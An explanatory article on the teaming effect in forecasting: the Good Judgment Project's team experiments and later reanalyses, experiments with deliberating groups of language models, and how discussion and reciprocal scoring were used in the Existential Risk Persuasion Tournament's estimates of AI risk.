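# The teaming effect in forecasting and its use in AI-risk tournaments

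## The Good Judgment Project's randomised test of forecasting teams

The teaming effect is the improvement in accuracy when forecasters discuss questions in a team instead of working alone. The best-known evidence for it comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of geopolitical events, and the project randomly assigned some of them to teams, who forecast more accurately than those working alone. Organisers of forecasting exercises on AI risk, above all the Forecasting Research Institute, later included group discussion partly because of that work, as in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022.

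The Good Judgment Project's geopolitical questions stayed open for about three months on average, while some questions in the AI-risk tournaments concern the year 2100, so nobody can score the answers yet. How far the project's result applies to these tournaments depends on what the experiment measured, and the one-line summary that teams beat individuals leaves most of that out.

### The tournament and its scores

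The questions came from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A National Academy of Sciences report had called for systematic tracking of intelligence analysts' probability forecasts, and IARPA responded with a tournament among five university-based research groups, which the Good Judgment Project won. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), each group built its own platform and ran its own contest on an identical set of questions. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and another was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January and April. In their magazine article *Superforecasting*, Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) count more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions across the tournament's four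 years.

IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast summed over the possible outcomes. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), which reports the team experiment, gives the example of someone who forecasts a 90% chance that an event will happen, and so a 10% chance that it won't. The score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question earns 0.5.

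The project averaged a forecaster's daily scores over all the days a question stayed open, so reaching the right answer earlier gave a better score. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a forecast that stays at 60% for fifteen days and then at 85% for another fifteen, on an event that does occur. The daily score is 0.32 in the first half and 0.045 in the second, which averages 0.1825 for the question.

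Two separate skills go into a good Brier score. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which the events happen: of all the things a person calls 70% likely, about 70% should come true. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. A weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every single morning has perfect calibration and no resolution at all. Sort N forecasts into bins, where the n_k forecasts in bin k share the probability f_k, the events in that bin happen at rate ō_k, and the rate over all bins is ō. Then

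$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - \bar{o}_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar{o}_k - \bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

The term in (f_k − ō_k) is the calibration error, the subtracted term is resolution, and ō(1 − ō) reflects how variable the events are, which no forecaster controls. The formula scores one side of a yes-or-no question, so every term doubles on the 0-to-2 scale. A calculation in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Daniel Kokotajlo's review for the research group AI Impacts (Kokotajlo, 2019), illustrates the value of resolution. Of two perfectly calibrated people, one who is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.32, and one who is always 93% confident and right 93% of the time scores about 0.13.

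The five research groups competed to produce the best aggregate forecast, a single forecast computed from many people's, such as their median. Discussion could improve individual forecasts without improving the aggregate, or the reverse, and arguments about teams tend to confuse the two effects.

### Why anyone expected teams to do worse

The argument for keeping forecasters apart is that independent forecasters make uncorrelated errors, which mostly cancel when their forecasts are averaged. If they talk first, they may all make the same mistake, which averaging can't remove.

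Psychologists had also identified many ways that groups go wrong. Members loaf and let others do the research. They herd towards the most common answer. In an information cascade, each person defers to the judgments already given instead of adding what they know. Groups tend to discuss facts that everyone knows and neglect those that only one member knows. In Irving Janis's account, groupthink occurs when a close-knit group's wish for unanimity overrides its members' motivation to appraise the alternatives. Horowitz and colleagues cite a 1996 review of experiments on judgmental bias, in which groups were less biased than individuals in some studies but more biased in a larger number.

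The argument for teams was that several people together know more than one person does. Team members can share news articles and catch each other's errors, and some people work harder when others are watching. Groups make these gains when they are cohesive, have strong performance norms and share an understanding of the task. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists independence versus interaction among the psychological disputes that a tournament could settle by scoring forecasts.

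### What the project randomised

The experiment ran over two seasons, from September 2011 to April 2012 and from June 2012 to April 2013, and covered 199 questions. Questions stayed open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 102. Participants needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. They were mostly American (76%) and male (83%), with an average age of 36, and they received $150 or $250 a season regardless of accuracy.

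In Year 1 the project randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine conditions, about 177 to each. The conditions crossed three levels of training (none, a module on imagining scenarios, or a module on probability, each about 45 minutes long) with three levels of contact:

- Independent forecasters worked alone.
- Crowd-belief forecasters also worked alone, but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts.
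- Team forecasters joined a group of up to 25 and discussed the questions on a website.

Other participants traded in prediction markets, and the project reported those results elsewhere. For Year 2, the project dropped the scenario module and the crowd-belief condition and capped teams at 15 members. Only some participants were newly assigned that year. Those whose condition continued stayed in it, so many Year 2 team members had already spent a season working in teams.

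Team members did not have to agree. Each entered a probability, which was scored individually. The website did not systematically show teammates' numbers, though members could mention theirs. Mellers emphasised this independence in the American Psychological Association's announcement of a follow-up paper, published by Medical Xpress as *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* (2015). She said people could share reasons and still forecast anonymously, which protected dissent. The experiment therefore tests how discussion affects individual forecasters, without the pressures on a committee that must produce a single verdict.

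### Teams, then crowd-belief forecasters, then people alone

In Year 1, team forecasters were more accurate than crowd-belief forecasters (t = 5.52), who were more accurate than independent ones (t = 5.92). Each gap was between five and six times its standard error. The overall effect of contact was large in both seasons (F = 60.68 in Year 1 and 62.76 in Year 2, with p below .001 throughout), although a later statistical challenge disputes how firmly such figures establish a team effect. Because participants chose which questions to answer, Mellers and colleagues standardised scores within each question before comparing people.

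Forecasters in the crowd-belief condition did not communicate with each other, but they still beat those who saw no one else's forecasts. Some of the apparent benefit of discussion may therefore come from people seeing others' forecasts and moving their own towards them. The difference between the team and crowd-belief conditions is a better measure of what conversation adds, but it could not be checked in Year 2, which had no crowd-belief condition.

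Mellers and colleagues conclude that the results "strongly disconfirm the expectations of pro-independence theorists". Individual scores don't quite support a conclusion that strong, because the argument for independence is about the average of many forecasts, and mediocre but uncorrelated forecasts can have a very accurate average.

Team members had clearly better resolution in both years, meaning they were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. The paper reports a calibration benefit from teams only in Year 2. Within teams, people who wrote more comments were also more accurate, with correlations between comments and Brier score of −.19 and −.22 (lower scores are better). These correlations are weak, and commenting was not randomly assigned. Keen forecasters presumably both comment more and forecast better.

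The gap depended a good deal on when people made their forecasts. These are the average Year 2 Brier scores for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Forecast made in | Alone, untrained | Team, untrained | Alone, trained | Team, trained | Elite teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Last week | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

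Midway through a question's life, forecasters without training scored 0.39 alone and 0.32 in teams, equivalent to steadily putting 56% and 60% on the correct answer. By the last week they scored 0.26 alone and 0.16 in teams, equivalent to about 64% and 72%. Trained forecasters showed almost no gap in the first week, scoring 0.42 alone and 0.40 in teams. In Year 2, training and teamwork also interacted, because untrained people working alone did much worse than everyone else. That group accounts for part of the average team advantage that year.

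If teams work largely by sharing news, we would expect a late advantage, because there is more news to share near the deadline and one member who has read the right article can update the rest. Forecasters of events in 2100 are in a position more like the first week of these questions. They are also much further from the answer, since the first week was typically only a few months before it was known.

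### Ten per cent or twenty-three

Published figures for the size of the effect differ by more than a factor of two. *Superforecasting*, by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, gives the larger figure, reporting that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. Kokotajlo quotes this line and infers that such percentages mean a lower Brier score. *Superforecasting Notes*, a reader's chapter summary, dates the figure to the end of Year 1. The natural reading is that it compares the typical team member with the typical person working alone.

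Six pages later, again in Kokotajlo's quotation, the book reports that teams of ordinary forecasters beat "the wisdom of the crowd" by about 10%. This smaller margin is over an aggregate forecast, in which averaging has already cancelled much of the error, leaving less for discussion to remove. This comparison also favours teams, and it is the one that bears on the old argument for independence.

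Comparisons with individuals also give a figure of 10%. Tetlock and colleagues credit "more engaging work environments" with a boost of roughly 10% over working alone, but that category combines teams with prediction markets. The announcement carried by Medical Xpress reports that teams did approximately 10% better than individuals, without showing the calculation. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), the paper behind the announcement, reports the effect as a correlation of −.30 between team membership and standardised Brier score. Its sample was limited to 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. Different seasons and samples may explain some of the gap between this 10% and the book's 23%.

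Timing could explain more of the gap between the two headline numbers. In Year 1, averaged over the three training conditions, team members' Brier scores were about 10% lower than independent forecasters' in the first week of a question, 17% lower in the middle and 27% lower in the last week. Both headline numbers fall within that range. Horowitz and colleagues, using data on 982 people from Years 2 and 3, describe ordinary teams as only slightly better than individuals.

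### A bundle of treatments

Random assignment shows that the team condition helped, but not which part of it did, because the condition included more than discussion. Team members received extra instruction in holding each other to high standards of evidence, explaining a forecast and criticising constructively. They also saw a leaderboard of team scores, which gave them a reason to care how their colleagues did. Nobody tested the discussion and these additions separately.

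In the version Horowitz and colleagues describe, team members could see one another's accuracy on each question after it closed. They could therefore learn whom to listen to, and status could depend on accuracy instead of confidence or job title. This requires a steady supply of questions whose answers become known.

Team members also put in more effort. Mellers, Stone and colleagues found that they deliberated longer and updated their forecasts more often, and both habits were associated with better scores. Multiplying the coefficients in their statistical model suggests that about a third of the team effect came through these two habits. That leaves most of the effect unexplained by them, which agrees with the 2014 paper, where the team advantage survived controls for how early and how often people forecast. Question choice is a smaller concern. Team members attempted fewer questions than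 people working alone, and the scoring rules gave everyone a reason to skip topics they knew little about. Standardising scores within questions corrects for differences in difficulty, but not for people answering only where they are well informed.

### The elite teams

The most striking numbers in the table belong to people the project did not choose at random. After Year 1 it took the top 2% of performers, five from each condition, and placed these 60 people, whom it called superforecasters, in five teams of twelve. It called this grouping of the best performers tracking. Opinion on the idea was divided beforehand. Some of the experts whom the project informally surveyed predicted that the top performers had been lucky and would fall back towards the average, and others that the label would go to their heads. Neither happened, and the elite teams beat every other group by a wide margin.

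Superforecasters also worked far harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 for members of regular teams, and answering 95 questions against 61. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, they were more likely than others to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions. Selection, effort and teamwork all favoured the elite teams, so a raw comparison with ordinary teams can't separate their effects. In *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, Mellers and colleagues (2015) describe superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created".

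Horowitz and colleagues tried to measure how much an invitation to an elite team improved forecasters' performance. They used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above a cut-off with people just below it, on the assumption that only luck separates them. Forecasters who narrowly qualified for an invitation did better the next year than those who narrowly missed, by about 0.27 standard deviations (standard error 0.035). The estimate includes people who declined the invitation, so it probably understates the effect of joining. This is decent evidence that the elite teams' success did not come from individual talent alone. But invited forecasters also got highly skilled colleagues, training and a prestigious title as well as teamwork, and most discussion groups can offer only some of these.

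### A stabbing in the Yellow Sea

On 1 September 2011 the tournament opened a question on whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one person by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams ended with an average Brier score of 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

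Mellers and colleagues use the case to illustrate how hard the task was. It also shows that one unlikely event can reveal little about who forecasts well. A constant forecast of about 15% would have scored 1.44, and one of about 19% would have scored 1.31. If the officer had survived, the trained teams would have scored better with those same forecasts.

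## Reanalyses of the team result and later experiments on group discussion

The Good Judgment Project's experiment showed that people in teams scored better, but not how their forecasts had changed. They might have learned more about each question, become less biased, or made smaller random errors. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduced a statistical model, called BIN, to distinguish these possibilities. Tetlock and Mellers were among the co-authors, and the data came from their project.

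### Bias, information and noise

In a simple example, a researcher flips a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows neither result should always answer 25%. One who hears the first result should answer 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and this variation is information because it tracks the outcome. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time answers 36% before any toss, which is too high, and this error is bias. Another forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss, mistakes it for a relevant one, and also answers 0% or 50%. Those answers still average 25%, so they are unbiased, but their variation is noise because it is unrelated to the outcome.

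For real events, Satopää and colleagues imagine a hidden quantity Z\*, the sum of all the signals for and against the event, which happens if Z\* is above zero. Each forecaster has a private reading of that sum, Z. Both quantities follow normal distributions, with the variance of Z\* fixed at 1. Then

$$\text{bias} = E[Z]-E[Z^*] \qquad \text{information}=\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Z^*) \qquad \text{noise}=\mathrm{Var}(Z)-\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Z^*)$$

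Information runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 a forecaster free of bias and noise would know every outcome. The forecaster reports the probability Φ(Z/√(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula assumes that people are unaware of their own bias and noise. Without that assumption, bias, information and noise can't be separated, because someone who knew how noisy they were would make less extreme forecasts, which would be indistinguishable from those of a less informed person with no noise.

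A single forecast isn't enough to separate the three parts either. If someone says 70% and the event doesn't happen, the cause could be bias, noise or bad luck. Across many people and events, the model treats a consistent lean in one direction as bias, movement that tracks the outcomes as information, and the remaining scatter as noise. It uses one value of each for a group of forecasters, so it describes the average team member rather than any particular one.

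To divide up the team gain, Satopää and colleagues replace the solo forecasters' values with the team members' values one at a time and calculate how far the expected Brier score falls at each step. The size of each fall depends on the order of the replacements. For example, if someone's forecasts swing at random between 0% and 100%, perfect information would not improve their score until the noise was removed, when it would help a great deal. Satopää and colleagues therefore average over all six possible orders, a solution from game theory called the Shapley value.

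### How much of the gain each part explains

The main analysis uses yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days, and each person's latest forecast as of 30 days before the outcome. Satopää and colleagues rephrased the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time. The last three rows of the table show the fall in Brier score that they attribute to each part, as a percentage of the solo forecasters' score.

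| | Untrained: alone → team | Trained: alone → team |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.42 → 0.31 |
| Information | 0.21 → 0.32 | 0.31 → 0.45 |
| Noise | 1.07 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.54 |
| Gain from less bias | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| Gain from more information | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Gain from less noise | 8.3% | 8.1% |

Lower noise accounts for about 59% of the gain for untrained forecasters and 45% for trained ones. Lower bias accounts for 26% and 34%, and better information for 14% and 21%. The total gain in the model is 14% for untrained forecasters and 18% for trained ones. The observed scores of trained forecasters improved by more than that, falling about a quarter (from 0.38 to 0.28 on the 0-to-2 scale), so the model doesn't account for all of the improvement.

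Team members had a good deal more information than people working alone, but noise in their forecasts kept much of it from improving their scores. Information therefore accounted for only a small share of the teams' advantage in accuracy.

Noise here includes overconfidence, since forecasts too close to 0% or 100% vary more than the evidence justifies. Satopää and colleagues suspect that team members became more careful because a wildly wrong forecast lowers a person's status among colleagues. They also concede that the noise term could include systematic effects that the model leaves out, although the method recovered roughly the right values from simulated data.

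The bias was a tendency to overestimate the chance of change. Of the project's three interventions (training, teamwork and elite teams), only teamwork clearly reduced it. The extra instructions that teams received may explain part of the reduction.

Satopää and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the last 60 days before the outcome. Among trained forecasters, noise reduction accounted for almost half of the team gain throughout. Information mattered more close to the deadline, and bias reduction further out. Late news therefore can't fully explain the team gain, which is mildly encouraging for using teams on distant questions. But 60 days is very short compared with 75 years. The bias estimate also depends on knowing how often change actually occurred, and nobody has a comparable frequency for catastrophes caused by AI.

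### Did anyone become a better forecaster?

The strongest challenge to the team result is *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, which Hauenstein and colleagues published in *Psychological Science* in 2024. They reanalysed the first two years of the tournament with item response theory, a method from educational testing.

Suppose students may choose which exam questions to answer. A student with 90% might be very able or might have picked the easy ones, and the raw mark can't tell us which. Item response theory estimates an ability for every person and a difficulty for every question at the same time, from the whole grid of answers. In the simplest version, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

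$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Ability is "latent": nobody observes it directly, and the model infers it from the answers.

Forecasting has the same problem as the exam. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that ordinary scoring gives equal credit for the same probability whether a candidate is running unopposed or in a very close race. *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* had already adapted the method to geopolitical forecasts, to compare people who forecast different questions or at different times.

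Participants in the Good Judgment Project could choose which questions to forecast and when. In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, a reply to the reanalysis by Hauenstein and colleagues, Mellers describes their model as having one latent ability and two latent strategic factors, question selection and timing. When Hauenstein and colleagues controlled for such factors, the effects of teams and training on latent ability mostly shrank or disappeared, and in some cases reversed. The strategic traits also distinguished superforecasters from other participants, so it is hard to say what the superforecasters were better at.

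Timing could explain this. In Year 2, the scores of untrained people working alone improved by 0.20 between a question's first week and its last, twice the largest gap between ordinary teams and individuals at any stage. If team members revise their forecasts more often because colleagues keep posting news, their scores improve even if their judgement doesn't. In a model with a separate timing factor, that improvement is attributed to timing, so the estimated effect of teaming on ability is smaller. The estimate can even become negative if team members do slightly worse than solo forecasters would have done on equally hard questions at an equally late date.

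Timing alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap between teams and individuals, because the gap appears at every stage of a question's life and remained after the original paper controlled for timing. Question choice is harder to rule out. The BIN analysis doesn't exclude either factor, because its participants also chose their questions, and a forecast carried forward to the 30-day mark could be recent for a team member and out of date for someone working alone.

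Forecasters were randomly assigned to work in teams or alone, so something about the team condition did improve scores. They chose which questions to answer and when after the assignment, and teamwork may have changed those choices, so a model that adjusts for them may remove part of the team effect. The adjustment can also make the groups less comparable, since team members who forecast early may differ from solo forecasters who forecast early. The reanalysis still weakens the inference from better scores to better judgement.

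Mellers replies that choosing questions and timing forecasts are "not bugs but features", skills that an accurate forecaster needs. That is a fair defence if the aim is to supply an intelligence agency with good forecasts, however they are produced. It applies less to a one-off exercise in which everyone answers the same questions over the same few weeks and no decisive news is expected. Teams in such an exercise would keep any benefit that came from better judgement, but not one that came from picking questions or waiting for news.

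Mellers has proposed to settle the dispute through an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which people who disagree follow rules they have agreed on. Every participant would forecast every question within the same period, and the researchers would vary only training and teamwork. These conditions would be much closer to those of an AI-risk tournament than the original experiment's were. The Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School lists the project as a funded research proposal.

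### What the better teams wrote

Teams also differed a good deal from one another. To find out why, Horowitz and colleagues studied the explanations that forecasters wrote alongside their predictions.

The elite teams wrote more and longer explanations, and kept writing after the first one. They also shared the writing more evenly. Their most prolific member typically contributed three to six times as many explanations as the average member, while in ordinary teams the ratio was eight or more on about half of the questions. Accuracy rose with the share of members who commented on a question, up to about 40% of the team, even after the researchers controlled for training and elite status.

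To study the content of people's first explanations, Horowitz and colleagues used a structural topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and set it to find 45 topics. One topic consisted of references to teammates, including thanks and mentions of following someone's lead. Two others consisted of analysis. In one explanation, a forecaster used an old random-walk model to calculate the chance that a price would reach a threshold, checked the result against option prices and asked colleagues to criticise it. Another forecaster had planned to skip a question about Turkish politics but decided to answer it after reading a colleague's links, so teamwork sometimes changed which questions people answered.

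Among elite teams, explanations that combined teamwork with analysis were associated with more accurate forecasts, but neither teamwork nor analysis alone was. The evidence is weak. The two interaction coefficients were 2.86 (standard error 1.15) and 2.21 (standard error 1.18), only the first of which is significant at the 5% level, and the pattern did not appear in ordinary teams. Participants were also not randomly assigned to write in a certain way, so good forecasters may simply write good explanations.

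### Better members do not guarantee a better average

All of the evidence so far concerns individual members' forecasts. An organiser who plans to publish a group's median cares about the aggregate instead. For n forecasts p_i with average p̄, and an outcome y that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't,

$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

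The error of the average forecast equals the average error of the individual forecasts minus their spread. Suppose two people forecast 90% and 50% for an event that then happens. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.26, while their average forecast of 70% scores 0.18. If they had talked beforehand and both settled on 70%, their mean individual score would have improved from 0.26 to 0.18, but the aggregate forecast would still have been 70%, with a score of 0.18.

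In the BIN results, noise reduction accounted for the largest part of the team gain. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in a companion paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. An organiser who averages independent forecasts may therefore already get much of the benefit of discussion.

Discussion is more useful when people disagree because they know different things. It can spread their private knowledge, whereas averaging treats the disagreement as noise and discards that knowledge. The same companion paper predicts mixed benefits from teams because discussion can also lead to conformity, a problem it predicts only the most skilfully run teams will avoid.

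*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Atanasov and colleagues (2017), directly compared aggregate forecasts from prediction markets and prediction polls. The study randomly assigned more than 2,400 tournament participants to markets, where they traded on outcomes, or to polls, where they stated probabilities alone or in teams. It covered 261 events over two seasons, and in both seasons market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. Team polls beat the markets only after the researchers gave old forecasts less weight, gave people with good records more weight, and recalibrated the result. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, team polls aggregated this way were the most accurate method.

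Teams can produce an excellent aggregate forecast, but this one depended on past scores. Weighting forecasters by their record requires questions that have already closed, as does checking that a recalibration works. Polls had their biggest advantage over markets early in long-running questions. This seems promising for forecasting distant events, but the comparison doesn't isolate the value of discussion.

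### Small groups that have to agree

Good Judgment Project teams never had to reach a common answer. Other researchers ask small groups for a consensus and then average across groups. On general-knowledge questions, four such consensus answers had proved more accurate than the combined answers of 5,000 people who did not confer. Dezecache, Dockendorff and colleagues started from this result in *Democratic Forecast* (2022) and extended the idea to predictions about the future. They found that small, organised groups of lay people did better than both individuals and crowds. The comparison with crowds is evidence that discussion can beat plain averaging, even when the participants are not a selected elite.

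### Groups of language models

Two recent experiments used AI language models in place of people. This allows controls that are impossible with people, such as a group of three copies of the same member, but the experiments can't show how people behave in a meeting.

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The questions had all closed before the analysis but after the models' training data ended. Each model first made its own forecast independently, then read all three forecasts with their reasoning and revised its own. Diverse groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while uniform groups contained three copies of one of these. In some groups all members had the same background facts, and in others each had different ones.

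The comparison was between the group's median forecast before and after the exchange, so it tested discussion against simple aggregation. Forecasts were scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, and lower is better.

| Group | Facts | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
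| Three copies | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Diverse groups improved by about 4%, while groups of copies did not improve. Only one of the four tests gave a significant result, and the standard correction for multiple comparisons, which was not applied, would raise its p-value to about 0.07. The experiment also failed to test the pooling of knowledge, because the background facts did not improve even the independent forecasts and so gave the models little useful information to pool.

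Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, tested something closer to a real conversation. They put three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) in a simulated chat room and told them to reach consensus within ten rounds of very short messages. In one task the models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar from 14 photographs. The group's consensus had a squared error of 0.164 on a logarithmic scale, against 0.195 for the plain average of the models' opening estimates. Discussion also made the models more accurate individually. Their average error fell from 0.230 in the opening estimates to 0.159 in private estimates given afterward.

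Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also ran a version that gave each model the others' numbers with no discussion, much like the crowd-belief condition of the original human experiment. This helped, but less than discussion did. Discussion among three copies of the same model did not help, whichever model was used.

In another task, the models forecast 12 group winners and 32 knockout matches at the 2026 football World Cup before each round began. They received only the team names and the question, with no access to news. The average of the groups' consensus forecasts was more accurate than the average of the independent forecasts on 31 of the 44 events (p = 0.0016). It was about as accurate as the prices on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. The sample is small and comes from a single competition, in which the market's favourite won 35 times.

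In both tasks, however, the Gemini model alone did better than the mixed groups. Some of the benefit of discussion may have come from weaker models moving towards a stronger one, which would also explain why copies of the same model had nothing to gain. An organiser who knew beforehand which model was best could have skipped the discussion. But the Claude model was the most accurate when the same three models judged conference papers, so the organiser would have needed a record of scored answers on the same kind of task to pick the right one.

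## Teams in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear war, biological threats and climate change. Nobody has a record of scored forecasts about human extinction, so the organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, couldn't choose forecasters by their past results on that question. Instead, it brought together people who knew about the risks and people who had forecast other things well, and rewarded them for persuading one another.

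### Who took part

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the institute's posts swap these numbers, but its full report lists 32 experts in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate, which adds up to 80. Also, 88 superforecasters answered the question on extinction from AI, so there must have been more than 80 of them.

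Analysts chose the experts from about 500 applicants based on their publications and work history, so the experts are not a random sample of any profession. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement work on existential risk. The superforecasters also chose whether to take part. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that three superforecasters declined the invitation because they thought the experts were wrong.

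### From private forecasts to mixed teams

The tournament had four stages, and participants explained their forecasts in writing at each one.

1. Everyone forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields. They discussed the questions on a website and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers put superforecasters and experts together in mixed teams, who discussed and revised again.
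4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and written summaries, and members could update once more.

Since only 32 of the 80 experts worked on AI, an AI specialist's first teammates were mostly specialists in something else.

All participants went through the same stages. The Good Judgment Project had a comparison group of forecasters who worked alone, but the XPT did not, so it cannot measure a teaming effect. Participants talked between their first and last forecasts, but they also had four months to think and read the news, and many dropped out. The XPT can therefore only show whether opinions changed during a period that included discussion.

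### Paying for forecasts that nobody can score yet

For questions that resolve by 2030, the institute set aside money to pay accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, which, like the Brier score, gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their true beliefs.

A bonus for accurate forecasts about 2100 would motivate hardly anyone. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring for the later dates. Participants gave their own estimates and also predicted the estimates of superforecasters and experts whose forecasts they couldn't see, but they earned money only for their predictions about other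 people's estimates.

Suppose the superforecasters' median is 0.4% and the experts' is 3%. One participant believes the risk is 10% but predicts medians of 1% and 4%. A simple version of the rule adds the squared errors in percentage points, so the penalty is (1 − 0.4)² + (4 − 3)² = 1.36. A second participant also believes the risk is 10%, assumes that most people agree, and predicts 8% and 10%. Their penalty is (8 − 0.4)² + (10 − 3)² = 106.76. The first participant scores better because they predicted other people's views more accurately, even though both hold the same view of the risk.

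There is some evidence that this kind of incentive improves forecasts. Karger described an experiment in which three groups of 500 members of the public forecast questions that would soon have answers. One group had no incentive, another was paid for accuracy, and the third was paid for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group, but researchers can't run the same check on questions about 2100.

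To encourage persuasion, the organisers also gave cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful. This rewards arguments that teammates like, which may not be the ones that would change an opponent's mind.

### Most of the gap survived

Before any discussion, the median superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 6%. By the end of the tournament, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The question counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction.

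Whether that counts as convergence depends on the measure. The gap more than halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the ratio only fell from 12 to about 8, which closed a sixth of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Karger puts little weight on the movement. The p-value is below .05 only if the forecasts were independent, which is hard to believe because the participants had been talking for months. Both groups also became less worried, so the gap narrowed because the experts' median fell further, not because the superforecasters moved towards the experts.

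In a post about future tournaments, written with Avital Morris, the organisers say they had expected deliberation to bring participants to similar probabilities, but participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as they had at the start.

These are the final medians for several outcomes by 2100.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in that field |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
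| AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2% | 12% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Natural causes, such as an asteroid, lead to extinction | about 0.004% | 0.004% |

The experts weren't gloomier about everything. On natural causes, where the historical record supplies a base rate, the groups agreed almost exactly.

The experts and superforecasters were also fairly close about AI technology. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what powerful AI would do to the world. This is consistent with a survey after the tournament, in which respondents were to assume that artificial general intelligence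 (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, so the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters'.

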